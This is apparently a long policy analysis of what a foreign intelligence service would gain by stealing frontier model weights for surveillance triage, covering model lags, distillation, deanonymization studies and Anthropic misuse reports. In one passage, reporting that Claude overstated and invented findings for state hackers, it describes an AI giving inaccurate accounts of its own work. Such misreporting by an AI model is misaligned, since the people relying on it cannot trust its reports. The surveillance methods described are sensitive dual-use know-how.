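The best comparison for the judging step is *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on pairs of records that professional analysts had marked as the same or different. One pair was two men called Khalid Mehmood on the same Pakistani list, whose fathers had different names. GPT-4o scored 99.0%, GPT-5.2 Pro 98.8%, an open 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 98.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 95.7% and the older rule-based program 91.3%. A program that called every pair a match would score 87%, so the gaps between these scores matter more than they appear to. The DeepSeek model was wrong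 on 2.7% of pairs and GPT-4o on 1.6%.

The language models made mostly two kinds of error. Some treated a one-day difference in birth dates as proof of two different people, as DeepSeek's model also did in Huyut's test. Others failed to match names written in different alphabets. Only about 4% of the pairs had names in different alphabets, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would work for a service that deals mainly with such names.

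*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) examined one cause. An older open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised that two names belonged to the same person 35% of the time when they were in Latin letters and 8.5% of the time in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. Much of the problem was that the model's threshold for declaring a match was too high. Its internal scores still separated matching names from different ones fairly well, and a service that holds the weights can read those scores and lower the threshold.

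A frontier lead is more plausible for informal dialect. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (November 2025) found that Gemini was the best at turning Tunisian Arabic typed in Latin letters into Arabic script, while two open models did badly. Both sides have released newer models since then.

Neither step links an alias such as "the doctor" to a real name that looks nothing like it, unless another field, such as a phone number, matches.

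### Misheard names and scanned forms

In *Named Entity Extraction from Noisy Input* (2000), Miller, Boisen and colleagues ran one name extractor on news transcripts from many speech recognisers. Its F1 fell by about 0.7 points for each extra point of word error rate. *Information Extraction from Broadcast News* found the same linear decline.

If that still roughly holds, a stolen recogniser would add little. On the Indian support calls described earlier, choosing Google's recogniser over the free one would raise F1 in English by about one point, and training a small recogniser on the company's own calls would raise it by about ten more.

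But a recogniser's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well it handles names, as Wei and Zhao's results suggested. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) compared 19 recognisers on items such as email addresses and commands, and found only a weak relationship between word error rate and the share of items they got exactly right. One reason is that names can be a small share of the words. They made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in Mansoor and colleagues' English dictation, so even the largest extra error on names, almost ten points, added only 0.2 points to a recogniser's overall error rate. In Arabic, the best combination of recogniser and extractor in *CV-18 NER* (2026) had an error rate of about 51% on names and other entities, and it did not use the recogniser with the fewest word errors.

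*FormBharo* (2026) tests the next step, in which a language model extracts facts from an imperfect transcript. It describes a telephone assistant that fills in a health enrolment form in Hindi. The table gives the share of form fields each model got right, first with perfect transcripts and then with transcripts from three commercial recognisers.

| Model | Perfect transcript | Saaras v3 | Scribe v2 | Nova-3 |
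|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95% | 89.97% | 89.37% | 84.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.41% | 92.22% | 92.03% | 85.83% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight, Chinese) | 99.56% | 90.92% | 58.66% | 86.09% |

GLM-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with two of the recognisers but failed badly with the third, Scribe v2. Scribe v2 was the most accurate recogniser by the measure its testers preferred, so the failure looks more like a fault in that pairing than a general weakness with noisy text. A service that tested its own system would notice the fault and change one of the models. The callers gave scripted answers to known questions, though, and extracting facts from those is much easier than picking them out of a conversation.

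A better language model seems to repair more misheard names. *RECOVER* (2026) used language models to correct names in machine transcripts, including those of air-traffic radio. The stronger model cut errors in names by 13% to 49%, depending on the recordings, and GPT-4o-mini cut them by 2% to 28%. The amount of context also matters. In *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025), giving the model a short list of similar-sounding names cut the error rate on names in lectures from 37% to 27% with one speech recogniser. In another test from the same paper, giving the model all the background material at once raised the error rate from 32% to 43%.

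Scanned forms cause similar losses. Miller and colleagues printed news articles, scanned them and extracted the names. F1 fell from 95% on the original text to 93% on clean laser-printed pages and 87% on degraded ones. These losses matter less for the typed OPM text than for old paper files and photographed documents.

### How the losses multiply

The strongest argument for caring about a few points of accuracy is that errors compound across steps. Suppose transcription, translation, extraction and linking each preserve a name 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, 66% of names survive all four steps (0.9⁴). If each step preserves 95%, 81% survive. A relation needs both of its names, so the share of relations that could survive rises from 43% to 66%, before counting errors in the relation itself.

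Repetition weakens that case, as it does for keyword search. If a name is mentioned three times independently, the chance that at least one mention is recognised correctly is 96% at the lower quality and 99% at the higher, though recognisers tend to repeat their mistakes. Repetition can't help recover a meeting that someone mentions only once.

To gain those 15 points, the stolen model would have to halve the errors at every step, and the evidence doesn't suggest it would. A Chinese service would gain little or nothing in transcription and translation, and in extraction a trained domestic model usually beats an untrained frontier one. Linking comes closest to halving, with GPT-4o making about 40% fewer mistakes than the free model, but both made so few that the difference was one pair in a hundred. If theft left transcription at 90% and added two points to translation, two to extraction and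 one to linking, the share of names that survived would rise from 66% to 69%.

The service could gain more by removing the translation step before extraction. The *FormBharo* models extracted facts from Hindi without translating it first. If each step preserves 90% of names, three steps preserve 73%, compared with 66% for four. The service can then translate only the messages that an analyst opens.

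A list of likely names could also fix the weakest step. With such a list, Alibaba's recogniser went from catching 62% of rare names to 99%. If the other three steps are each 90% accurate, that improvement would raise survival through all four steps from 45% to 72%. But the list works only for names the service already knows. For people who have never appeared in its files, the service has to rely on the quality of its models, and a stolen model might find a few people that the domestic one missed.

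## Can a service bring its domestic model up to the level it needs?

An intelligence service can probably bring its domestic model up to the level it needs for most triage. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model on sale. A service can improve that open-weight model for its own work by training it on intercepts it has collected or on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Neither method requires stolen weights, though stolen weights would make distillation much easier.

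### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored at least as high on an index that compares models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

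In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a wider gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The tests that DeepSeek reported suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably fairer, because it committed to its tests before seeing any results and two of those tests were not public. The research institute Epoch AI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) give figures in between.

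| Models compared with the frontier | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average | 4 months | since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Chinese models, average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
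| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |

The gap depends on the task. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on difficult science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another programming language, and 32% against 71% on hacking puzzles. None of the tests covered transcription, translation or extraction, where frontier models have shown little or no lead.

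The gap in hacking ability between Chinese and US models was still wide in July 2026, when the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. In September, however, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could write complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out in a joint report on Chinese models that Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

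Triage consists mostly of short tasks, such as reading a message, which takes a linguist minutes. This favours the domestic model. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models took about four months to match closed ones on tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, but that both kinds could do shorter tasks. The estimate is based mainly on programming data, so it is only a rough guide to intelligence work.

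### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

If open-weight models stay four months behind, a free model will match a stolen one four months after the stolen model's release. If thieves copy the model on its release day and need a month to get it running, the service has three months of use before a free model catches up. If the stolen model's lead shrinks steadily, it averages about 38% of its original size over those three months. With a lag of eight months, the service has seven months of use, and the lead averages about 44% of its original size. Real models improve in jumps, so the lead would hold for some weeks and then drop.

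Stealing an unreleased model would give a service a longer lead, since companies may have a model that reaches a given score well before they sell one. The service could also steal each new model as it appeared, but it would have to defeat the developer's security every few months.

The faster frontier models improve, the sooner a stolen copy becomes outdated. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a stolen copy would fall eight points behind in about seven months. Eight points was also the average gap between open-weight and frontier models in 2026, but that gap corresponded to a lag of only four months, which suggests that the frontier was then rising faster than 14 points a year.

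The lag could also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would make a stolen copy useful for longer.

The stolen model's lead matters most for fresh intercepts. A service that has held the OPM files since 2015 loses little by waiting another four months for a free model as good as the stolen one, but it can't wait that long to process an intercepted call about a delivery this Thursday. However, fresh intercepts must first be transcribed and translated, and the stolen model has little or no lead in those tasks.

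### States with no strong models of their own

A state with no AI industry has almost the same domestic alternative as China does, because it can download the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike a Chinese service, it can't ask a Chinese company for a model whose weights are still private.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about eleven Nvidia H200 chips. A stolen frontier model might well need as much. A state that can't run the free model probably can't run the stolen one either, and it would gain more from buying chips or using a smaller model.

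Such a state also depends on foreign developers continuing to publish. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Other countries would keep the copies they already hold, but those copies would go out of date as stolen weights do. A state that refused to use Chinese models would have to fall back on Amazon's Ergo. A stolen frontier model would then stay ahead for about six months instead of three.

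The state may have to do some training itself for a small language, but that doesn't require a large AI company. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national language model on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The best-documented attempt to build a language model from intercepts is by Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which trained one on Palestinians' communications. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed the model in a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had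 already described it in a little-noticed lecture in Tel Aviv.

The army set up a team to work on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The team asked OpenAI for direct access to its model so it could build the model into the unit's offline system, but OpenAI refused. (The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which is different from running them on a closed network.) Sayedoff said the existing models also had a basic flaw, because they could process the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the dialects people speak.

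Stealing OpenAI's weights would have solved only the first problem. The models lacked spoken Arabic because there was little of it on the internet, but Unit 8200 had a great deal. One source said that even a call with no intelligence value, such as someone telling a friend to come outside, was "gold" for training.

The project sped up after October 2023, when reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit for the war in Gaza. Employees of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model company, also worked on it during reserve duty. A service in a country without an AI industry could not get its expertise by calling up civilians, as this unit did.

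One source said that the unit trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic. Recorded calls alone can hardly account for that. A four-minute call at 150 words a minute contains 600 words, so it would take about 167 million such calls, and the investigation reports millions of conversations. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* also mentions text messages, and Sayedoff said that the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. Much of the training text therefore probably did not come from speech. The speech had to be transcribed first, presumably by machine, so the model would have learned from the transcription errors too.

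The army was already using smaller models for much of the triage while the large one was in training. According to +972 Magazine, they classified material, transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew and supported keyword searches. Two sources said the army used them to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders in the West Bank could read the results in Hebrew without going through the unit's language centres, and they chose people to arrest from growing lists. Sources said arrests had increased significantly.

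These sources were less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests they made possible. A vague suspicion was often enough for detention without trial, so a false alarm did little harm to the army but great harm to the person detained. A service that acts on such weak evidence has little reason to pay for a more precise model, but one looking for a single foreign agent among thousands of officials has much more reason to, because each false lead takes up its analysts' time.

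The large model was meant to do more than the small ones. Ori Goshen, AI21's co-chief executive, said officers could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met and get an answer drawn from scattered sources, but he warned that the answers often make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. It was unclear whether the army had deployed it, and the army did not answer specific questions about it.

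The unit's data will probably stay useful longer than its model. Developers have released many better models since 2024, and the tests on Tunisian Arabic showed that some now handle dialects. A free model from 2026, trained further on the same intercepts, might well beat the one the unit built. A stolen model trained on them would be harder to match, though size made only a little difference among models trained to extract information.

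### Chinese military models

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, collects Chinese military patents, papers and purchasing records on generative AI for intelligence. The most ambitious design comes from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state arms maker NORINCO. The academy applied for a patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025.

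The patent starts from a military model based on ChatGLM, a family of open models from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. The academy proposed to fine-tune it on public information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check and add to the training examples. The fine-tuning would be parameter-efficient, adjusting only a small part of the model and so needing far less computing. A separate store of recent intelligence, updated in real time, would give the model facts it had not learned in training.

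A patent shows what somebody designed, not that it works or that anybody uses it. Haver did not test the technical claims and warned that developers have a motive to exaggerate them. The academy is also a weapons research institute, not one of the services that would hold the OPM files. But the design shows that by late 2024 Chinese engineers were planning to adapt a free domestic model to intercepts.

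Most of the other examples concern public sources such as news sites and social media. Military researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama to work with such sources, arguing that existing models made up too much to be used as they were. One military institute designed a model to write Chinese briefs from English websites, and the National University of Defense Technology patented a way to extract events from text.

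The purchasing records show how quickly the Chinese military takes up new domestic models. By late May 2025 they contained more than 150 references to DeepSeek, some of them repeats, with the earliest from that February. TRS, a contractor that says it has supplied an open-source intelligence model to military customers, had built DeepSeek's R1 into its main product by March, two months after R1 came out. If intelligence services move at the same speed, two months of the lag would pass before the new model was in use, and a stolen model might take longer to install.

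Secrecy makes training on intelligence harder. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences listed the shortage of training text, including the difficulty of using state secrets, among the main obstacles. A model can repeat parts of its training data, so training it on several agencies' secrets could expose them to everyone who uses it. Unit 8200 could pool its Arabic material inside one organisation, but a Chinese service that wanted to combine police, military and foreign intelligence records would have to settle who could query the resulting model.

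Private companies have done the same with much less secret material. Securus Technologies, which runs telephone services for American prisons, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that it had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons to look for signs of crime. Like a signals agency, it holds a huge archive of recorded calls that no outside AI developer has.

Unit 8200, the ordnance academy and Securus have published no tests of their models against a frontier model. Their cases show that organisations with large archives choose to train their own models, but not how good those models are. The best-measured example is still the small recogniser trained on Indian support calls, which made less than half as many errors as Google's.

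### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer discards the bad answers and uses the rest to train a weaker model, the student, to answer similar questions in a similar way. This training uses the teacher's answers, not its weights. The student learns the skills that the questions draw out, so distillation can transfer a skill such as sorting messages but can't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities.

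Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which is relevant to translating intercepts.

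Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents. One paper came from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could process sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks.

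An intelligence service could use the same method for messages by having an American model label or translate public texts that resemble its intercepts, then training a domestic model on the results. This would not require sending any secrets abroad. But public texts are an imperfect substitute. If the real intercepts are full of dialect and private references, the training data won't include examples of how the American model would handle them.

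In the case closest to triage, researchers at the North University of China, which has ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, and GPT-3.5 was already old when Unit 96941 published its paper in 2025. Each group either couldn't get a better model or didn't need one. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for breaches of its rules.

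Some of the papers in the review describe distillation that need not involve an American model. The National University of Defense Technology, for example, used it to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which is ordinary engineering. The number of papers therefore overstates how much the Chinese military has taken from American developers.

### Does distillation explain China's progress?

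In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed.

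The evidence of large-scale distillation is strong. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises what three American developers disclosed that February. Anthropic alone traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

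It is much harder to say how much the Chinese models gained. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation. To settle the question, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the companies could do.

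The advisory's details also raise doubts. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and CAISI dates GPT-5's release to around August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used every model on the list to make the original R1.

The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar limit. The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference by 17 July. Five weeks is enough time to refine an existing model by training it on Fable 5's answers, but not to build one from scratch. Fable 5 could have improved particular skills in Kimi K3, but most of its knowledge must have come from earlier training.

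Distillation has probably sped up Chinese progress, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of that progress. If Chinese developers depend heavily on answers from American models, a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap between the two countries' models and make stolen weights more valuable. Otherwise, Chinese models will keep improving with or without a crackdown.

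### Stolen weights as a teacher

These accusations concern a model's answers, not its weights. A company that distils Claude through false accounts gets text and needs the developer's computers for every new answer, while a thief with the weights needs nothing more from the developer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list espionage, smuggled chips and distillation as separate ways in which China draws on American AI. The disclosures of February 2026 and the advisory's main charges document distillation, so they aren't evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model. Public records are also a poor guide to whether such a theft has happened, because the thief would want to keep it secret and the victim might not know about it.

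Stolen weights would remove most of the obstacles to distillation. The developer could no longer close the service's accounts. It also couldn't alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training, which the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to do when they suspect distillation. Most importantly, the service could run the stolen model on its own machines and use it to label real intercepted calls like those the domestic model would have to sort. Unit 96941 couldn't do this with GPT-3.5 because it had to keep classified material away from that model.

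The weights would also let the student learn more from each example. Suppose the teacher has to classify a call as relevant or irrelevant. A customer who asks through the developer's website gets only the answer "relevant". Whoever runs the weights can also see that the model gave "relevant" a probability of 60% and "irrelevant" 40%. Training on those probabilities teaches the student that the decision was close, whereas with the answer alone it would learn to treat the call like an obvious case.

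The service's own chips would still limit how many answers the stolen teacher could produce. The student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, including its mistranslations of dialect, unless linguists caught them. Without stealing anything, the service could use Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's latest model as the teacher on the same intercepts, and its linguists could label the hardest cases. The theft would help only to the extent that the stolen model is a better teacher than a free one, and for sorting and translation that difference seems small.

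Even so, a stolen model might stay useful longer for training other models than for reading intercepts and stolen data. A free model could match it within months, but the service could still use the examples the stolen model had produced to train each new domestic model. The service could also pass the weights to Chinese AI companies, whose general models have more to gain from training on a frontier model's output than a system for sorting phone calls does. If that improved the domestic alternative, the service would have less reason to use the stolen model for everyday triage.

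## What could a frontier model find that a chain of smaller models would miss?

A frontier model could connect records that look worthless on their own, which a chain of smaller models would probably discard. American models also lead Chinese ones by much more on long, multi-step tasks than on translation or extraction, so a stolen model is most likely to be useful for finding these connections. But the lead lasts only months, and most searches through an old archive can wait that long.

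### Labelling items and investigating a collection

Transcription, translation, extraction and the usual kind of ranking all deal with one item at a time. To rank messages, a model compares each one with a description of what the service wants and gives it a score. That score doesn't depend on the other messages, so the service can split millions of them among many copies of a small model.

An investigation starts with a question whose answer may be spread across several records. The model writes a search, the service's software runs it, and the model reads the results, notes its findings and chooses the next search. It continues until it has an answer or runs out of leads. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

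An investigator also has to notice what is missing. If a man phones his brother every Sunday but skips the call the week of a theft, the archive has no record of the skipped call for a model to score. Somebody has to work out what the archive should contain and check whether it does.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models could synthesise thousands of intercepted documents and interpret indirect language that the NSA's older tools could process only in isolation. They could also search by meaning, but free embedding models already do that. Model quality is more likely to matter when combining information from many documents.

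### Three harmless records

In the call from the port city, a man said that the machine would leave on Thursday and that the doctor wanted his money the old way. Suppose the service's archive also holds three records from the same port. In an email, a woman congratulates her cousin, a dentist, on selling his practice and buying a fishing boat, the *Marisol*. A boatyard invoice is for fitting the *Marisol* with a hoist that can lift two tonnes. The harbour log records the *Marisol* leaving every Thursday evening and returning on Friday.

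A model that scored each record separately would correctly mark them as family news, a repair bill and routine traffic. If the system then deleted every low-scoring record, no later step could recover the dentist.

An investigating model would start from the call and might ask who near the port could move a heavy machine by sea on a Thursday. It would find the boat in the log and learn from the invoice that the boat could lift the load. From the email, it would learn that the owner is a dentist, whom people might call "the doctor". It could then check whether the *Marisol* ever sells fish. If the harbour's records list a catch for every other boat but none for this one, that is another clue. A database could match the boat's name in the log and the invoice, but it wouldn't connect "the doctor" with a dentist.

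Weak clues can narrow a search quickly when combined. Suppose 50,000 adults live around the port, people might call one in 100 of them "the doctor", and one in 500 has the use of a boat with a heavy hoist. The nickname alone leaves 500 candidates, and the boat alone leaves 100. If the clues are independent, we would expect only one stranger to fit both by chance (50,000 × 0.01 × 0.002). If one such boat in five sails on Thursdays and one in ten never lands fish, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.02.

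The weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes the clues are independent. Perhaps tourists arrive on Thursdays and the dentist takes them diving overnight. That one innocent explanation would account for the sailing day, the hoist and the missing fish. A model that tries enough questions on a large archive will also find coincidences that fit some of them.

The chain of smaller models missed the dentist because it discarded the records and had no component to generate the question. The service could avoid the first problem by storing the records in a searchable index. A domestic model can also generate the question, so the value of a stolen model depends on how much better it is at choosing searches and judging the results.

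### Linking people by what they wrote

The best measurements of this kind of work come from research on online privacy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell that two profiles with no shared identifiers belonged to the same person. They took 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn page to an account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

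For comparison, they adapted a method that other researchers had used to identify people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings. Their version compares lists of attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. The newer system first used an embedding model to select the 100 most similar accounts. A cheap language model then chose one of them or none, and a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, checked whether the chosen account belonged to the person.

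| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then language models, with GPT-5.2 reasoning briefly | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then language models, with GPT-5.2 reasoning at length | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it could hardly ever distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Language models improve on it much more than they improve on ordinary software for joining tables, which already works well. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* draws the same contrast between older intelligence platforms, which typically linked data sets through shared identifiers such as a name or telephone number, and language models, which can use the substance and style of what someone wrote.

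The last two rows of the table show the effect of longer reasoning by one model. This is only a rough guide to what a better model would add, though both should improve the final judgment. Longer reasoning made no real difference at 90% precision, but at 99% it raised recall by nine points, or about 90 more people out of 987. So a service that can tolerate one wrong link in ten would have little reason to want a stronger model for the final judgment, while one that needs nearly every link to be right might gain a good deal. On a harder test, which matched people's comments across different film forums, longer reasoning helped at both precision levels, but recall at 90% precision rose only from 5.2% to 8.5%.

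Lermen and colleagues built their systems from American models, so the results don't show how well a Chinese model would have done. But the study appeared in February 2026, and free models are three to eight months behind, so a service could probably have downloaded one about as capable as GPT-5.2 by October at the latest. The study therefore supports using a capable language model to link people, but it doesn't support stealing one.

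The smaller models mattered too. The system is a cascade in which they discard most candidates and leave at most one account per person for GPT-5.2, the larger model, to examine. Even a better final model couldn't recover an account that the embedding search left out of the top 100.

Recall also depends on how much people have written. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. An OPM file that contains interviews with neighbours and colleagues would give a model much more information than a hotel booking. Recall fell as the number of candidates grew, from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated to about 45% for a million accounts, well beyond the range they tested.

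Real targets would probably be harder to find. People who link their own accounts may not be trying to hide, and everyone in the main test had an account to find. In another test, on Reddit users' comments from different periods, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

In another test, an agent searched the web freely for the people behind 338 Hacker News accounts, again with direct identifiers removed. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each account cost $1 to $4. The agent was also given transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, who had not linked themselves to anything. It named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could verify, and two wrongly, and for the other 22 it found no one or refused.

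Lermen and colleagues think the models used the same clues a skilled human investigator would and mainly made the work cheaper. The researchers gave the models the question, "Who is this?", which is the same for every account. They did not test whether a model could work out that a missing catch of fish matters, which is a different skill.

### What state-linked groups have asked Claude to do

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. At one technology company, the hackers had Claude query the databases, pick out proprietary information and sort its findings by intelligence value. In Anthropic's outline of such an operation, Claude works for two to six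 hours, then a person spends 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

In this case, Claude sorted the stolen data by value before it had left the victim's network. This triage is closer to labelling than to investigation, because Claude was putting findings into categories and the account doesn't describe it combining clues from separate records.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. Some of the passwords and other credentials it listed as obtained didn't work, and some of the discoveries it labeled critical were public information, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic gave no error rate and didn't compare Claude with another model. A hacker can detect a false password as soon as he tries it, but an invented connection between two people in an archive could stay in the files on them for years.

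The group sent stolen material to the computers of Anthropic, an American company, so Anthropic could study the operation, ban the accounts and warn the victims. Running either Claude from stolen weights or a free Chinese model would have prevented that.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which a Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, along with registry data on over half a million companies. In the same wider campaign, the group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. That sounds like conditioning, which free models can also do. The group also combined stolen hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to choose further targets, but Anthropic did not attribute that step to AI.

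The case closest to an investigation concerned Uyghurs in Syria. An operator working in Chinese had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Anthropic believed, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, including profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure.

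In the OPM interviews, a better model seemed most likely to help with this kind of judgment. A complaint about rent, a mention of a sister and a bitter joke may come from three different conversations and together suggest a man who might take money. But Anthropic did not report how many of the profiles were right or whether anyone agreed to work for the operator.

A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Even 2,000 a month would be about 100 every working day, so most were probably short profiles, and the staff can't have checked them closely.

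Other reports concern theft more than analysis. In Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the security company Gambit reports that a small group used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit says the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting mobile communications and compiling dossiers, but did not use it to analyse the dossiers.

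Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) points out that none of the surveillance operations used Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This suggests weaker models were good enough to expand surveillance, but it doesn't show that stronger ones would have added nothing. Anthropic disrupted these operations between January and July 2026, and Fable 5 became public only in June, so most of the operators had little or no chance to use it.

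### Where American models lead by more

An agent's errors accumulate because each search depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose an investigation takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 82% of investigations (0.99²⁰), while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed in 54%.

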